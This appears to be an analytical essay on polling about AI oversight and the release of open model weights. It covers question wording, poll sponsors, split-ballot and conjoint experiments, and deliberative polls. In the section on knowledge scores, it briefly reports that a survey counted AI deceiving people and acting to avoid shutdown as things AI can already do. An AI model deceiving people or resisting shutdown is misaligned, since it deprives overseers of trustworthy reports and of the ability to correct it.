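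The 15-country survey by the consultancy Public First found China ahead on AI capability but behind on trust. In 11 of the countries, a clear majority thought China was ahead of the United States on AI, according to The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*. The countries surveyed included Britain, Canada, India, Nigeria and Vietnam, but not China itself, GZERO Media (2026) reported in June.

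People who admire Chinese AI but distrust China might find open weights attractive, because they could run a Chinese model without sending their data to China. China would still decide whether to publish the model, and the survey's published findings don't show whether these people would want that.

### Are the answers comparable?

Survey results may differ between two countries because of how people answered rather than what they think. Translation is one cause, because a literal translation can change the question slightly. French has two words for "regulate". *Réglementer* means to impose rules, while *réguler* can mean merely to keep something in balance. Spanish speakers usually call open source *código abierto* (open code), which would steer respondents towards code, although the contested part of an AI release is the weights.

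Another cause is the setting in which people answer. Pew interviewed people by telephone in most of the richer countries and face to face in India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and several others. Some people are reluctant to criticise their country to a stranger in person. The Melbourne study, unlike Pew, included China, where respondents may also wonder who will see their answers, so high approval there is hard to interpret.

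In India, 89% of adults trusted their country to regulate AI, the largest share in any country surveyed, and 71% had "a lot" of trust. But only 46% said they had heard or read even a little about AI. At least 43% of the sample (89 − 46) therefore trusted India to regulate AI but did not report having heard of it, and these people were probably expressing confidence in the country itself.

The samples differ as well. Gillespie and colleagues found that 80% of people in emerging economies regularly used AI on purpose, and named India among the countries where the pattern was strongest. That is hard to reconcile with Pew's 46%, from roughly the same months. The most likely explanation is that their study reached mostly educated Indians who are often online, in which case its results are weak evidence about the rest of the country.

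Small changes in wording can also change how countries rank. *Public Opinion*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centred AI, reports a survey in which the United States ranked last, with 31% of Americans trusting their government to regulate AI responsibly. In Pew's survey the American figure was 44%, ahead of Japan, Italy, Brazil, Argentina and Greece. Pew asked about people's "country" and the other survey about their "government", and a person who dislikes the president may still trust the courts. The averages across countries were close (54% in one survey, a median of 55% in the other), and Indonesians were very trusting in both.

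Comparisons within one country are more reliable than comparisons between countries. If Nigerians tend to give polite or enthusiastic answers, that should raise their reported trust in all four regulators, so it can't easily explain why they trusted their own country least. Likewise, the finding that Canadians prefer the EU to the United States is more reliable than the finding that Indians trust their country more than Canadians trust theirs.

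The age of these surveys is a smaller worry, because Ipsos (2026) found across 32 countries that attitudes to AI had changed little since 2023. Opinions of the American government can change faster, so Pew's figures on trust in the United States may be out of date.

### Countries that download their models

None of these international surveys reports a question on whether developers should publish the weights of powerful models. National pollsters in the EU, Canada, Australia, India or China may have asked one, perhaps in a language that reviews of the research don't cover.

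The gap matters most in countries without a leading developer. A software company in Nairobi can build on an open model from Alibaba without asking permission or paying for each request. If the Chinese government stopped Alibaba from releasing open models, the Nairobi company would have to rent access from a foreign supplier or do without. Kenyans also bear some of the risk, since a criminal could use the same model against a Kenyan bank, and the Kenyan government could not have prevented its release.

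A pollster in such a country would need to ask at least two questions: whether the home government should restrict the use of foreign open models, and whether the developer's home country should be able to stop their publication. A Kenyan who wants cheap access might answer no to both, while someone who worries about fraud might answer yes to both. Since 61% of Kenyans trusted China to regulate AI effectively, some of them may be content to let the Chinese government decide whether Chinese developers can publish their models.

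British pollsters have asked something close to the first question. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's poll of late 2025, fewer than a quarter disagreed that the government should give priority to British AI companies, even if that meant not using more powerful foreign products. The question did not include the option of running a foreign open-weight model on British computers, which would give Britain some of the independence while keeping some of the extra power.

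## How much do the answers depend on the wording?

Most Americans favour checks on AI when a question presents both sides, but the size of the majority varies a lot. In one survey in June 2026, between 59% and 78% of voters chose federal oversight, depending on the question. One-sided wording can reduce support to a minority. In 2024, support for the same Californian bill was 77% in a poll conducted for its supporters and 28% in one conducted for its opponents. Opinion on open release could easily be as sensitive to wording, since few people know much about it.

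### Eight questions about federal oversight

In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute asked likely voters eight questions about federal oversight. Its *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full wording. In the table, "both sides" means that respondents read a case for and a case against before they answered.

| Choice | Dangers named | Arguments | For oversight | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support or oppose government safety testing | Cyberattacks, biological and nuclear weapons | Both sides | 59% | 23% |
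| Government-led or company-led standards | Risks to the public and national security | Both sides | 62% | 24% |
| Required or voluntary review | None | None | 65% | 22% |
| Support or oppose a formal safety review | "Serious risks" | Both sides, with a comparison to other products | 65% | 19% |
| Formal review or light-touch oversight | None | Both sides, with a comparison to new drugs | 68% | 20% |
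| Focus on safety review or on opportunity | Cyberattacks, biological and nuclear weapons, infrastructure | Both sides | 69% | 19% |
| Support or oppose required safety tests | Large-scale harm, use by "bad actors" | Both sides | 71% | 13% |
| Guardrails or no regulation | Biological weapons, loss of human control | None | 78% | 8% |

Support for oversight seems to depend on the alternative. Oversight had its largest lead against no regulation. It did less well against options with some safeguards, such as voluntary tests or standards that companies write for themselves.

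The other differences have no clear pattern. Two of the questions named almost the same dangers, yet support was 59% in one and 69% in the other. Support was 68% in the question that made a comparison with drug approval, only 3 points higher than in the plain choice between required and voluntary review. In the two questions without arguments, support was 65% and 78%.

The lowest figure may reflect politics more than wording. That question described tests the federal government was already arranging with AI companies, and 56% of Democrats supported them, compared with 65% of Republicans. Some Democrats may have been reluctant to give the Trump administration more influence over the industry, and others may have thought testing alone was too weak.

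The 19-point range is too wide to be sampling error. Since the same people answered both questions, the standard error of the difference depends on how many of them switched sides:

√((b + c − (b − c)²)/n)

Support for oversight ranged from 59% to 78% depending on the question, and this 19-point range is unlikely to be chance. At most, 41% of respondents chose oversight in the 78% question but not in the 59% question, and 22% did the reverse. Even in this extreme case, the survey's effective sample of 544 gives a standard error of 3.3 points, so the range is more than five standard errors. A 3-point gap between two questions could still be chance.

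But none of these comparisons isolates the effect of a phrase. The AI Policy Institute says in its report that it gave different wordings to random parts of its sample, and it presents the range from 59% to 78% as the result. Its toplines suggest instead that every respondent answered all eight questions, because they list a separate base (the number of people asked) for questions that went to only some respondents, and they list none for these eight. The questions at the two ends of the range also differ in the alternative offered, the dangers mentioned, the arguments given and the policy itself.

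Oversight led by at least 36 points in all eight framings, and the institute concludes that support persists across them. But all eight came from an organisation that favours oversight, and opponents would have worded some of them differently, as they did in California.

### A ban with 63% support, or 21%

In the June survey, respondents also considered a temporary ban on building more powerful AI systems. They preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred guardrails, meaning mandatory safety and security standards, to the ban by 66% to 21%. The description of the ban was nearly identical both times.

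At least 42% of the sample (63 − 21) therefore chose the ban in the first pairing but not in the second. Those answers would be consistent for anyone who prefers guardrails to a ban and a ban to no regulation. But a newspaper could cite a real result to report either that 63% of voters want a ban or that 21% do.

Support for a local ban on data centres dropped in the same way, from 57% if the data centres had no AI-specific rules to 38% if their AI systems were subject to guardrails.

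Daniel Colson, who runs the institute, told TIME in 2024 that when the institute's polls offer a "third path" between stopping AI and giving industry free rein, people overwhelmingly want it. He may well be right, but people who haven't thought much about a subject often like a middle option whatever it is, and the pollster chooses the options on either side. If the choices were voluntary testing, required testing and a certifying board with a veto, required testing would be in the middle and the board would look extreme.

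The May 2024 question on open-sourcing powerful AI models had no middle option. Someone who wanted a model published after an outside test, or only once defenders had used it for six months to repair their software, had to answer yes, no or don't know. 56% said no and 15% said yes. If the institute had also offered release after testing as an answer, fewer people would probably have said no, and fewer might have said yes.

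### How phrasing can move an answer

Some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read, especially if they have no firm view. Survey researchers call this acquiescence. It may have affected three statements in the June survey, which came without counterarguments and won more agreement than any of the eight questions won support:

- 86% agreed that there should be a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful AI systems.
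- 84% agreed that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI and that Congress should ensure somebody addresses it.
- 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it.

The statements are also easy to like, so the habit of agreeing may explain little of the support for them. The institute could have tested this by giving half of the sample opposite statements, such as that companies should be free to build smarter-than-human AI before they know how to control it. If about 82% disagreed, the habit of agreeing would hardly matter. Another problem is that the statement about Congress joins two claims, so a respondent can't accept one and reject the other.

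In the May question, answering "yes" meant supporting open release. Any tendency to say yes regardless of the question would have raised the 15% who supported it, so it can't explain why so many people were opposed.

The off-switch result shows how much a short statement can leave out. Nobody can guarantee an off switch for a model that strangers have already downloaded, so the condition that 86% of voters support would, taken literally, rule out open weights for the most powerful systems. Few of these voters probably realised this, and some might have answered differently if they had.

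A vivid danger can also affect people more than an abstract one. In an April 2023 YouGov poll of 1,000 American adults, 43% were at least somewhat concerned that the human race would come to an end. Later in the same poll, 66% were at least somewhat concerned that nuclear weapons would end it. These answers are inconsistent, since anyone who fears that nuclear weapons will end humanity also fears that humanity will end. Naming a cause presumably brought it to mind. The May 2024 question set a vivid danger, biological weapons, against an abstract benefit, democratisation. A concrete benefit, such as a rural clinic being able to keep its patients' records off a company's servers, would have been easier to picture.

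Leaving out one side's arguments altogether should matter more. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *AI Polling Report* (2023) found that 77% of 1,006 Americans supported a dedicated team of government AI experts. When respondents had to weigh a "big government" counterargument, 62% wanted the government to have its own experts instead of relying on consultants and technology companies. The two questions differed in other ways, so the counterargument may not account for the whole 15-point difference.

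Loaded words are harder to judge, because some of them also carry information. "Powerful" sounds threatening, but without it the May question would also have covered thousands of small, harmless models. "Bad actors" is more clearly loaded, because it implies that these people shouldn't have the models, and "democratises" appeals to people's approval of democracy. These two terms influence answers in opposite directions, and the result doesn't show which had the larger effect. Some changes of wording matter little. GovAI's review of the research describes a 2018 survey in which respondents gave similar answers about which applications used the technology, whether they read about AI, robots or both.

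Earlier questions can affect how people answer later ones. If the institute asked its June questions in numbered order, the three statements about control came before the questions that produced 71% and 78%, the highest support of the eight. By then, respondents had also been reading about cyberattacks and biological weapons for several minutes. In May 2024, a question about terrorists came before the one on open release and probably raised opposition too, but the size of the effect is unknown.

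Question order doesn't always have much effect. An earlier YouGov poll had asked about AI causing human extinction after a question that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity", and critics complained. In the April 2023 poll, YouGov asked about extinction before that question and listed eight other possible causes alongside AI. In both polls, 46% were at least somewhat concerned about AI causing extinction. But YouGov made several changes at once, and some of their effects may have cancelled out.

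Finally, a "don't know" option lets people without an opinion say so. In May 2024, 29% chose it. If the institute had left it out and those respondents had split like everyone else, opposition would have been 79% instead of 56%, and support 21% instead of 15%. Opposition would have looked stronger, even though the ratio between the two sides was the same. People without an opinion may also split differently from everyone else when they have to pick a side, since they are more likely to be influenced by whichever argument they read last.

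### California's SB 1047

Several groups polled Californians about Senate Bill 1047 in the summer of 2024, and the polls' sponsors disagreed about the bill. It would have required developers of the largest AI models to test them and guard against catastrophic harm. According to The American Prospect, a political magazine, it applied only to developers that spent more than $100 million training a model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

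Part of the dispute was about open models. Critics feared that companies would stop publishing weights if they might be liable for what others did with them. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* explains that the bill required a kill switch only for copies of a model under the developer's control, not for copies that other people had downloaded.

David Binder Research conducted the first poll, *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024), for the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that co-sponsored the bill. The poll described a proposal to make companies test "the next generation of most powerful AI systems" before release and add "reasonable safeguards" if a system could help someone shut down the power grid or create biological weapons. Respondents read nothing about the proposal's costs or the arguments against it.

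In July, the AI Policy Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) presented arguments from both sides. It included the opponents' concern that the bill would hit small and open-source developers hardest, but it also had them accusing the bill's supporters of "fear mongering". That accusation probably persuaded few respondents who were already a little afraid.

In August the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, released its own poll. Rosenblatt (2024), in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*, first told respondents that AI could bring the state $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs in five years. In the next question, Rosenblatt told them that the bill would create an agency "to determine how AI models can be developed", that small start-ups could pay tens of millions of dollars in fines if they didn't implement "orders from state bureaucrats", and that companies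 might leave California. The question didn't mention safety tests or catastrophic harm.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047, said that the question "describes a made-up bill no one is authoring". The Chamber replied that the wording came from the bill's own text on penalties. But the description was misleading about whom the bill would affect, because hardly any small start-up could spend $100 million training a model.

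The most useful poll came in September. After critics objected to the AI Policy Institute's earlier surveys, Colson wrote new questions with Dean Ball, a researcher at George Mason University's Mercatus Center who was sceptical of regulating AI. In the institute's resulting poll, *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, the opponents' case was mainly that the bill could centralise power in the industry by harming open-source AI, which they consider essential for competition, innovation and AI safety research.

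| Poll (2024) | Respondents | Arguments | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research, May | 800 likely voters | None against | 77% | – |
| AI Policy Institute, July | 1,000 Californians | Both sides, written by the institute | 59% | 20% |
| Rosenblatt, August | 1,005 likely voters | Only against | 28% | 46% |
| AI Policy Institute with Ball, September | 1,018 likely voters | Both sides, written jointly | 62% | 25% |

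Support under the joint wording was close to the levels in the institute's own polls, which were 65% in early August and 70% later that month. Either the institute's own wording hadn't inflated support much, or its web panels leaned towards regulation regardless of the wording. The Chamber's result was 34 points below the joint one, and the co-sponsor's was 15 points above it.

The two texts in effect described different bills, and respondents with no other source of information judged the version they were given. A voter could reasonably support a rule that makes wealthy companies test dangerous products and oppose one that lets bureaucrats fine start-ups. So these gaps don't mean that opinion on the bill swung by 49 points over the summer, or that people would say anything a pollster wanted.

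The supporters led by 37 points on the bill itself, but their lead shrank each time the joint poll then asked about the bill's merits in another way. When respondents read longer arguments, including that Congress should deal with long-term risks, 54% agreed more with the supporters and 28% with the opponents, a lead of 26 points. When they read who was on each side, the lead was 15 points, 48% to 33%. The supporters' list included Elon Musk, the *Los Angeles Times* and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, while the opponents' list included the former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi and many start-ups and investors. Seeing names like these gives people a reason to answer according to whom they like.

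On a question close to the dispute over open weights, 54% of respondents to the joint poll were more worried about bad actors using AI for malicious purposes, and 31% were more worried about the concentration of power in Big Tech and closed-source models. The 31% is twice the share who favoured open release in May 2024. The two polls covered different populations, and a person can worry about concentrated power but still think open release is a bad remedy. Even so, more people seem to sympathise with the argument for openness than a yes-or-no question about publishing powerful models reveals.

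In the July poll, support varied between two questions put to the same people. Although 59% supported the legislation, only 47% said that their state representatives should vote for it, and the undecided share rose from 22% to 38%. So at least 12% supported the bill without saying that legislators should vote for it. By the second question, respondents had read about eight of the bill's provisions and seen the main arguments twice. Perhaps the details made some of them less certain, or perhaps they felt able to judge an idea but not to tell a legislator how to vote.

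Among the same respondents, 74% supported the bill's safety measures for advanced models, but 53% supported a new state office to oversee compliance. Only 13% opposed the office, and a third weren't sure. A poll on release authority would probably find a similar gap between support for a rule and support for a named enforcer.

### Do sponsors get the answers they want?

Answers about SB 1047 depended on the wording, and the bill's supporters and opponents each found that the public agreed with them. Economic Security Project Action, a co-sponsor of the bill, commissioned YouGov to poll 1,136 registered voters across the country. Its *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) gives the result in its title but doesn't give the wording of the question.

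Polls on other AI laws follow the same pattern. In 2025, when Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws, Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* reported that 59% of voters were opposed. Common Sense Media, which campaigns for children's safety online, also opposed the ban. In 2026, the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, polled constituents of California congressman Jay Obernolte and found that 56% opposed his efforts to weaken the state's AI laws on catastrophic risk.

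TechNet, an industry group that wanted a single federal standard, found in a November 2025 poll that 69% of voters thought one was important. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute found that only 16% would forbid states to regulate AI. These results are compatible, because half of the institute's respondents wanted states to regulate until Congress passes a law, and those people could also think a national standard is important. Each sponsor asked about the part of this view that supported its own case.

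A poll's sponsor can influence what the public hears by picking the topic, approving the wording, and deciding whether to publish. The last is the hardest to detect. The American Prospect reports that the Chamber got its SB 1047 poll into an influential POLITICO newsletter before releasing the full results. GovAI notes that firms and political pollsters generally keep their findings private; so if a company had paid for a poll on open weights and disliked the results, outsiders would probably not know.

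A poll's results may also match its sponsor's position because that position is popular. The Annenberg Public Policy Center, a university centre with no AI bill to promote, found that 65% of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. The Maryland survey, in which experts from both sides checked the arguments, found 79% support for testing some AI programs before use. So the majorities for regulation in sponsored polls are probably real, though the sponsors may have enlarged them.

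The AI Policy Institute's two national polls on open-sourcing powerful models lack this kind of check. No advocate of open weights seems to have written a rival question, and nobody has published a joint one. The joint SB 1047 poll gives some reason to think the institute's general approach is fair, but it doesn't show whether the arguments in the May 2024 question were fair.

### Experiments on wording

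Comparing polls is a poor way to measure the effect of wording, because polls also differ in their samples and dates. In April 2023, the research group Rethink Priorities (2023) asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates drugs, and estimated that 70% of adults thought so. Monmouth University had asked a very similar question in January and found 55% support. Rethink Priorities had drawn its respondents from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and public interest in AI had grown quickly over the three months. Either of these, rather than the wording, could explain the 15-point difference.

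A split-ballot experiment avoids this problem by giving different wordings to random parts of one sample, so only the wording or chance can explain a difference in their answers. YouGov ran one in its April 2023 poll, after more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter calling for a six-month pause on some AI development. A third of the sample was asked about the pause with no background. Another third read about the letter first, and the rest read about the letter and its critics.

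| Wording | Support a pause | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| No arguments | 57% | 22% |
| The letter and its fears | 61% | 19% |
| The letter and its critics | 60% | 20% |

YouGov concluded that the wording had little effect. The numbers fit that conclusion, but the experiment was too small to prove it. Each group had about 333 people, so the 95% margin on the difference between two groups is

1.96 × √(0.57 × 0.43/333 + 0.61 × 0.39/333) ≈ 0.075,

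or 7.5 points, and slightly more after weighting. The true effect of mentioning the letter could be anything from a small drop to a rise of 11 points.

The difference between YouGov's two polls was larger. The wording that mentioned the letter and the fears expressed in it produced 69% support in the first poll, soon after the letter was published, and 61% in the second. The wording was identical, yet support fell by about three standard errors. News coverage had probably faded by the second poll, and the question came at a different point in the questionnaire.

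Rethink Priorities asked about the same pause but wrote "some" technology leaders instead of "more than 1,000" and added that others disagreed. It found that 51% supported the pause and 25% opposed it. Respondents could also choose a neutral answer, and 20% did, so that option may explain the lower support as much as the more cautious description does.

Good news about AI seems to reduce support for regulating it, even when the news has nothing to do with safety. In an experiment with 2,142 Americans, positive messages about AI's effect on the environment lowered support for AI regulation (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025, *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*). A sentence about the benefits of open models in a survey question could plausibly lower support for approval rules too.

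The largest experiment here, Lundgren and Tallberg's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), concerned the content of AI rules. It surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Respondents chose between two hypothetical proposals whose features varied at random (a conjoint design). Each proposal aimed at either innovation or safety, put either governments or technology firms in charge, and applied either nationally or internationally.

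Proposals aimed at safety were 12 percentage points more likely to win than those aimed at innovation. If the two aims came up equally often, safety proposals won about 56% of the time. On average, people also preferred governments to firms and international rules to national ones, but these effects were only roughly 3 points each. Americans also preferred governments, but had no clear preference between international and national rules. Brazilians leaned slightly towards firms.

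So for the public as a whole, the purpose of a rule seems to matter considerably more than who enforces it. That would make it harder to learn from polls who should hold release authority. But Lundgren and Tallberg asked about AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, and offered only governments and firms as the bodies in charge. In the workplace, people had no clear preference between the two. Who decides could matter more to people when the decision is irreversible, or when independent experts are an option.

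### An experiment on open weights

A pollster could apply the same method to open release. Every respondent would read about a company that has built one of the most capable AI models so far and is deciding whether to publish it. The rest of the text would vary at random:

- **The description.** Half would read that the company may make the model "open source". The other half would read that it may let anyone download and change it.
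- **The risk.** Half would read that criminals could use the model to break into computer systems, and that nobody could take it back. The other half would read nothing about risk.
- **The benefit.** Half would read that hospitals and small businesses could run the model on their own computers without sending anyone their data. The other half would read nothing about benefits.
- **The decider.** Each respondent would read about one body: the company, a federal agency, a panel of independent experts, the president or an international organisation.

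Respondents would then answer, in random order, whether the company should be allowed to publish the model and whether the named body should have the final say on its publication. Both questions would include "not sure" as an option. Naming the company and the decider would remove the ambiguity of "we" in the earlier polls.

There are 40 versions of the text (2 × 2 × 2 × 5), but the experiment doesn't need a large sample for each. Since the pollster draws every feature independently, all the people who read "open source" can be compared with all those who read "download and change", and the other features balance out on average. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d between two groups when opinion is about evenly split, each group needs

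n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.25/d²

people. For a difference of 5 points, that is 1,568 in each half, or 3,136 altogether. These are effective numbers. If weighting costs as much precision as it did in the June 2026 survey, the pollster needs about 5,800 respondents. Each of the five deciders would then have an effective group of about 627, enough to detect a difference of 8 points between any two of them. A 3-point effect like the one in the seven-country experiment would probably go unnoticed.

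Testing whether two features interact, for instance whether the risk matters more to people who read "download and change", would take about four times as many respondents as testing for a main effect of the same size. A pollster with a limited budget should test only for main effects.

If support were clearly higher for "open source" than for "download and change", the familiar phrase would have led earlier polls to overstate support for openness. If mentioning the benefit raised support by 20 points, much of the opposition in May 2024 would have depended on which arguments the institute included. If all the differences were small, the existing results would be more credible, despite their age. An advocate of open weights should write the sentence about benefits, and an advocate of controls should write the one about risks. Both should agree before the first interview to publish everything.

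## Are these settled views, and do they survive information and debate?

Americans seem fairly settled in wanting someone to oversee AI, but much less settled on who that should be or on open release. Some opinions about technology change a lot when people study and discuss the subject. Organisers have run several exercises of this kind on AI, but none appears to have asked participants whether developers should publish the weights of powerful models.

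### Opinions made up on the spot

Researchers interviewed the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960, and many gave different answers to the same policy questions. The political scientist Philip Converse found that, on whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, answers four years apart matched about as weakly as answers two years apart. If people's views had drifted gradually, the four-year match should have been weaker. Converse concluded that a minority had a fixed opinion and everyone else answered more or less at random. Political scientists call an answer given on the spot by someone with no prior opinion a non-attitude.

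In the late 1970s, George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked people about a fictitious "Public Affairs Act". About a third gave an opinion. Far fewer did so when the interviewer first asked whether they had one.

John Zaller, another political scientist, proposed a different explanation in 1992. He argued that most people have several real but conflicting thoughts about an issue, which he called considerations, and base their answers on whichever ones come to mind.

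People can have a view on the open release of AI models and still give unstable answers until they think it through. For example, a woman might have seven reasons to oppose release and three to support it. If she answers from the first reason she thinks of, she'll say no 70% of the time and contradict herself in 42% of pairs of interviews (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). If she thinks of three and goes with the majority, she'll say no 82% of the time and contradict herself in 30% of pairs. If she thinks of all ten, she'll always say no.

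A third explanation, from Christopher Achen, is that vague questions make people with firm opinions look inconsistent. The question of whether "we" should open source powerful models is vague.

### What the two accounts predict about open weights

If Converse's account applies to open weights, many respondents will split roughly evenly between the answers offered, be unable to give reasons, and often switch when a pollster asks again. A briefing would create opinions where there were none, so polls taken before it would be a poor guide to what people think afterwards.

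If Zaller is right, wording should push answers in a predictable direction. A question that mentions terrorists should bring the dangers to mind and raise opposition to open release, while one about hospitals keeping their data private should lower it. People should be able to give reasons on both sides. A good briefing would make their answers steadier, and the earlier polls would at least show which way people leaned.

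Nobody appears to have asked the same people about open release twice, a month apart, and asked for their reasons each time. A pollster could do this to find out whether their views are settled.

Some evidence on AI in general supports Zaller's account. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025. Of these, 69.5% agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended consequences and 51.7% agreed that it would have valuable unintended outcomes, so at least 21% agreed with both. Asked about AI's effect on society, half chose the middle answer, "somewhat beneficial". Some had probably weighed good against bad, and others may have picked the middle because they didn't know.

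### Which opinions look firm?

Opinion on open release seems weak. In both of the AI Policy Institute's polls on the subject, about three in ten people took neither side. Most people probably don't know the vocabulary. Eom and colleagues found that fewer than half of Americans had heard anyone say that AI can "hallucinate", which is a much more common term than "open weights". GovAI's review of the research found that many surveys assumed respondents were familiar with AI. Rethink Priorities warned in 2023 that questions on such a new and complicated topic could produce "pseudo-opinions", and found that 72% of adults worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives.

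Answers can shift a lot when a pollster adds an alternative, as with the temporary ban on more powerful AI. These shifts are a weaker sign that views are unsettled, because people with a clear order of preference would also switch if they preferred the new option.

Support for caution, however, has been high and steady. In the December 2025 Fox News poll, Balara reports, eight in ten voters favoured developing AI carefully and two in ten favoured moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China. The split was almost the same the following May, when Fox asked voters to choose between protecting the public and promoting innovation. Support for the Maryland survey's proposal to test some AI programs before use changed by only 2 points in a year. CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, reports changes of 3 and 4 points for two other proposals, both on deepfakes.

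Steady totals don't prove that individuals have steady opinions, because people who switch in opposite directions cancel out. But random answers are unlikely to produce a lopsided result. In the institute's May 2024 poll, 15% said yes to open-sourcing powerful models. If people with no opinion were equally likely to say yes or no, at most 30% of the sample could have answered at random, made up of the 15% who said yes and an equal number who said no. Counting the 29% who said they didn't know, up to 59% of the sample might have had no opinion. The table applies the same reasoning to two other polls.

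| Question | Not sure | Answering at random, at most | No opinion, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification or no regulation (AI Policy Institute, January 2025) | 20% | 14% | 34% |
| Open-source powerful AI models (AI Policy Institute, May 2024) | 29% | 30% | 59% |
| Who should oversee AI (Balara, December 2025) | – | 50% | 50% |

In the Fox poll, the least popular of five answers got about 10%, so up to half of the voters could have been picking an answer at random. The real share is probably much lower. That limit could also be wrong if people with no opinion tend to favor one answer, for instance after reading about biological weapons.

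Support for oversight therefore looks firmer than opposition to open release or support for any particular overseer. Preferences about the overseer seem weak because the most popular choice changes with the options offered, a third of Americans weren't sure whether the federal government or the states should lead, and "none of the above" was the most common answer in RAND's survey. A split between several candidates isn't evidence of weak opinion by itself, since people can disagree firmly.

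People in French-speaking Switzerland also agreed more on strict regulation than on who should be responsible for it. According to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), 70% of 734 respondents there wanted public authorities to regulate the development of AI strictly, and 12% disagreed. When asked who should have primary responsibility for governing AI, 31% chose the Swiss government, 17% chose independent oversight bodies and 27% didn't know.

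### What do people who know more want?

The Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults compared people who knew a lot about AI with people who knew little. Respondents said which of 16 things AI could already do, and the pollster grouped respondents by how many answers they got right. The table gives results from Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). "Expert-level AI" means systems that work on their own and match skilled professionals at a wide range of tasks.

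| | High score (12–16) | Moderate (8–11) | Low (0–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the sample | 24% | 61% | 15% |
| Never develop expert-level AI, or only once it is safe and controllable | 71% | 58% | 45% |
| Develop it through normal business processes, or as fast as possible | 18% | 16% | 21% |
| Curing diseases is a good reason to develop it | 91% | 83% | 68% |
| Systems pursuing their goals in harmful ways is a good reason not to | 72% | 62% | 56% |
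| First choice to decide on its development | International scientific organisations | International scientific organisations | The tech companies developing it |

People with high scores were more cautious but also more enthusiastic about curing diseases. They may have had more considerations on both sides, as Zaller's account would suggest. GovAI's review similarly reports that people who understand AI better are often more optimistic but sometimes more worried about particular risks.

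The gap between high and low scorers doesn't show that teaching people about AI makes them more cautious or turns them against company control. The high scorers were older and better educated, which could explain some of the gap. The test may also have measured worry, not only knowledge. Two of the correct answers were that AI can already deceive people and that it can already act to avoid being shut down. People who fear AI are more likely to believe both, even if they know nothing about it.

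The result also depends on how the pollster measures knowledge. Among people who called their own knowledge advanced or expert, 46% supported unrestricted development, compared with 39% of low scorers. Support was 52% among people who work in AI or machine learning. Some of these respondents have jobs that depend on the industry, and some may overrate what they know. To find out whether learning changes people's views, researchers have to ask them before and after they learn something.

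### How a deliberative poll works

A deliberative poll measures what a cross-section of the public thinks before and after studying a subject. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method in the 1980s, and organisers have since run more than 150 in 50 countries, according to Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*

Meta paid for one about AI chatbots in October 2023, in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. As Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, describe it, the process went like this:

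1. YouGov interviewed about 16,000 members of its opt-in panels and asked whether they would join an online discussion. About 5,500 were interested.
2. The organisers invited 3,974 of them and kept the other 1,502 as a control group. In the end, 1,545 people took part.
3. Participants received a briefing on 38 proposals, with arguments for and against each. An advisory committee had vetted it.
4. They discussed the proposals in small groups by video. Software managed the queue of speakers, encouraged quiet people to talk and stepped in if anyone was rude.
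5. Each group agreed on questions, and a panel of experts with competing views answered them in front of everyone.
6. Participants and the control group answered the survey questions again.

The control group shows how much opinion would have changed without deliberation. If approval of a proposal rises by 5 points among participants and by 2 in the control group over the same weeks, the best estimate of the effect of deliberating is 3 points. The comparison is imperfect because people who spend a weekend discussing chatbots may differ from people who only fill in a survey, even if both had said they were interested. In the Meta forum, 39% of the people invited took part, while 74% of the control group completed the second survey.

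Participants became somewhat more positive about AI in all four countries. The share who had used a chatbot also rose (from 60% to 71% in the United States), so trying the technology may have changed some minds as much as the arguments did.

Deliberation can also reduce support for rules. Fast and Liu, in *Youth and Technology*, describe a deliberative poll of first-time American voters. Support for requiring parental consent before under-16s could use social media fell 16 points, as participants came to value young people's autonomy and doubted that anyone could enforce the rule.

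| Statement or proposal | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AI has a positive impact: United States (Chang and colleagues) | 50% | 54% |
| AI has a positive impact: Germany (Chang and colleagues) | 56% | 61% |
| AI has a positive impact: Spain (Chang and colleagues) | 66% | 75% |
| AI has a positive impact: Brazil (Chang and colleagues) | 78% | 82% |
| Parental consent for social media under 16 (Fast and Liu) | 55% | 39% |
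| Yearly digital literacy and privacy test for ages 13 to 18 (Fast and Liu) | 42% | 35% |

The young voters' doubts about enforcement matter for open weights, because a ban on publishing weights would face the same objection. But these voters were judging rules that would have applied to people only a little younger than themselves, and they might have been more willing to restrict a large company.

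Totals like these don't show whose opinions changed. In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) distinguish deliberation that changes who agrees with whom from deliberation that shifts everyone's opinions by a similar amount in the same direction. If the people most opposed to open release before a discussion were still the most opposed afterwards, their first answers probably reflected a real attitude, even if average opinion had shifted. If the ranking of people from most to least opposed bore little relation to the earlier one, many of the first answers may have been close to random.

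### Deliberation on oversight and agents

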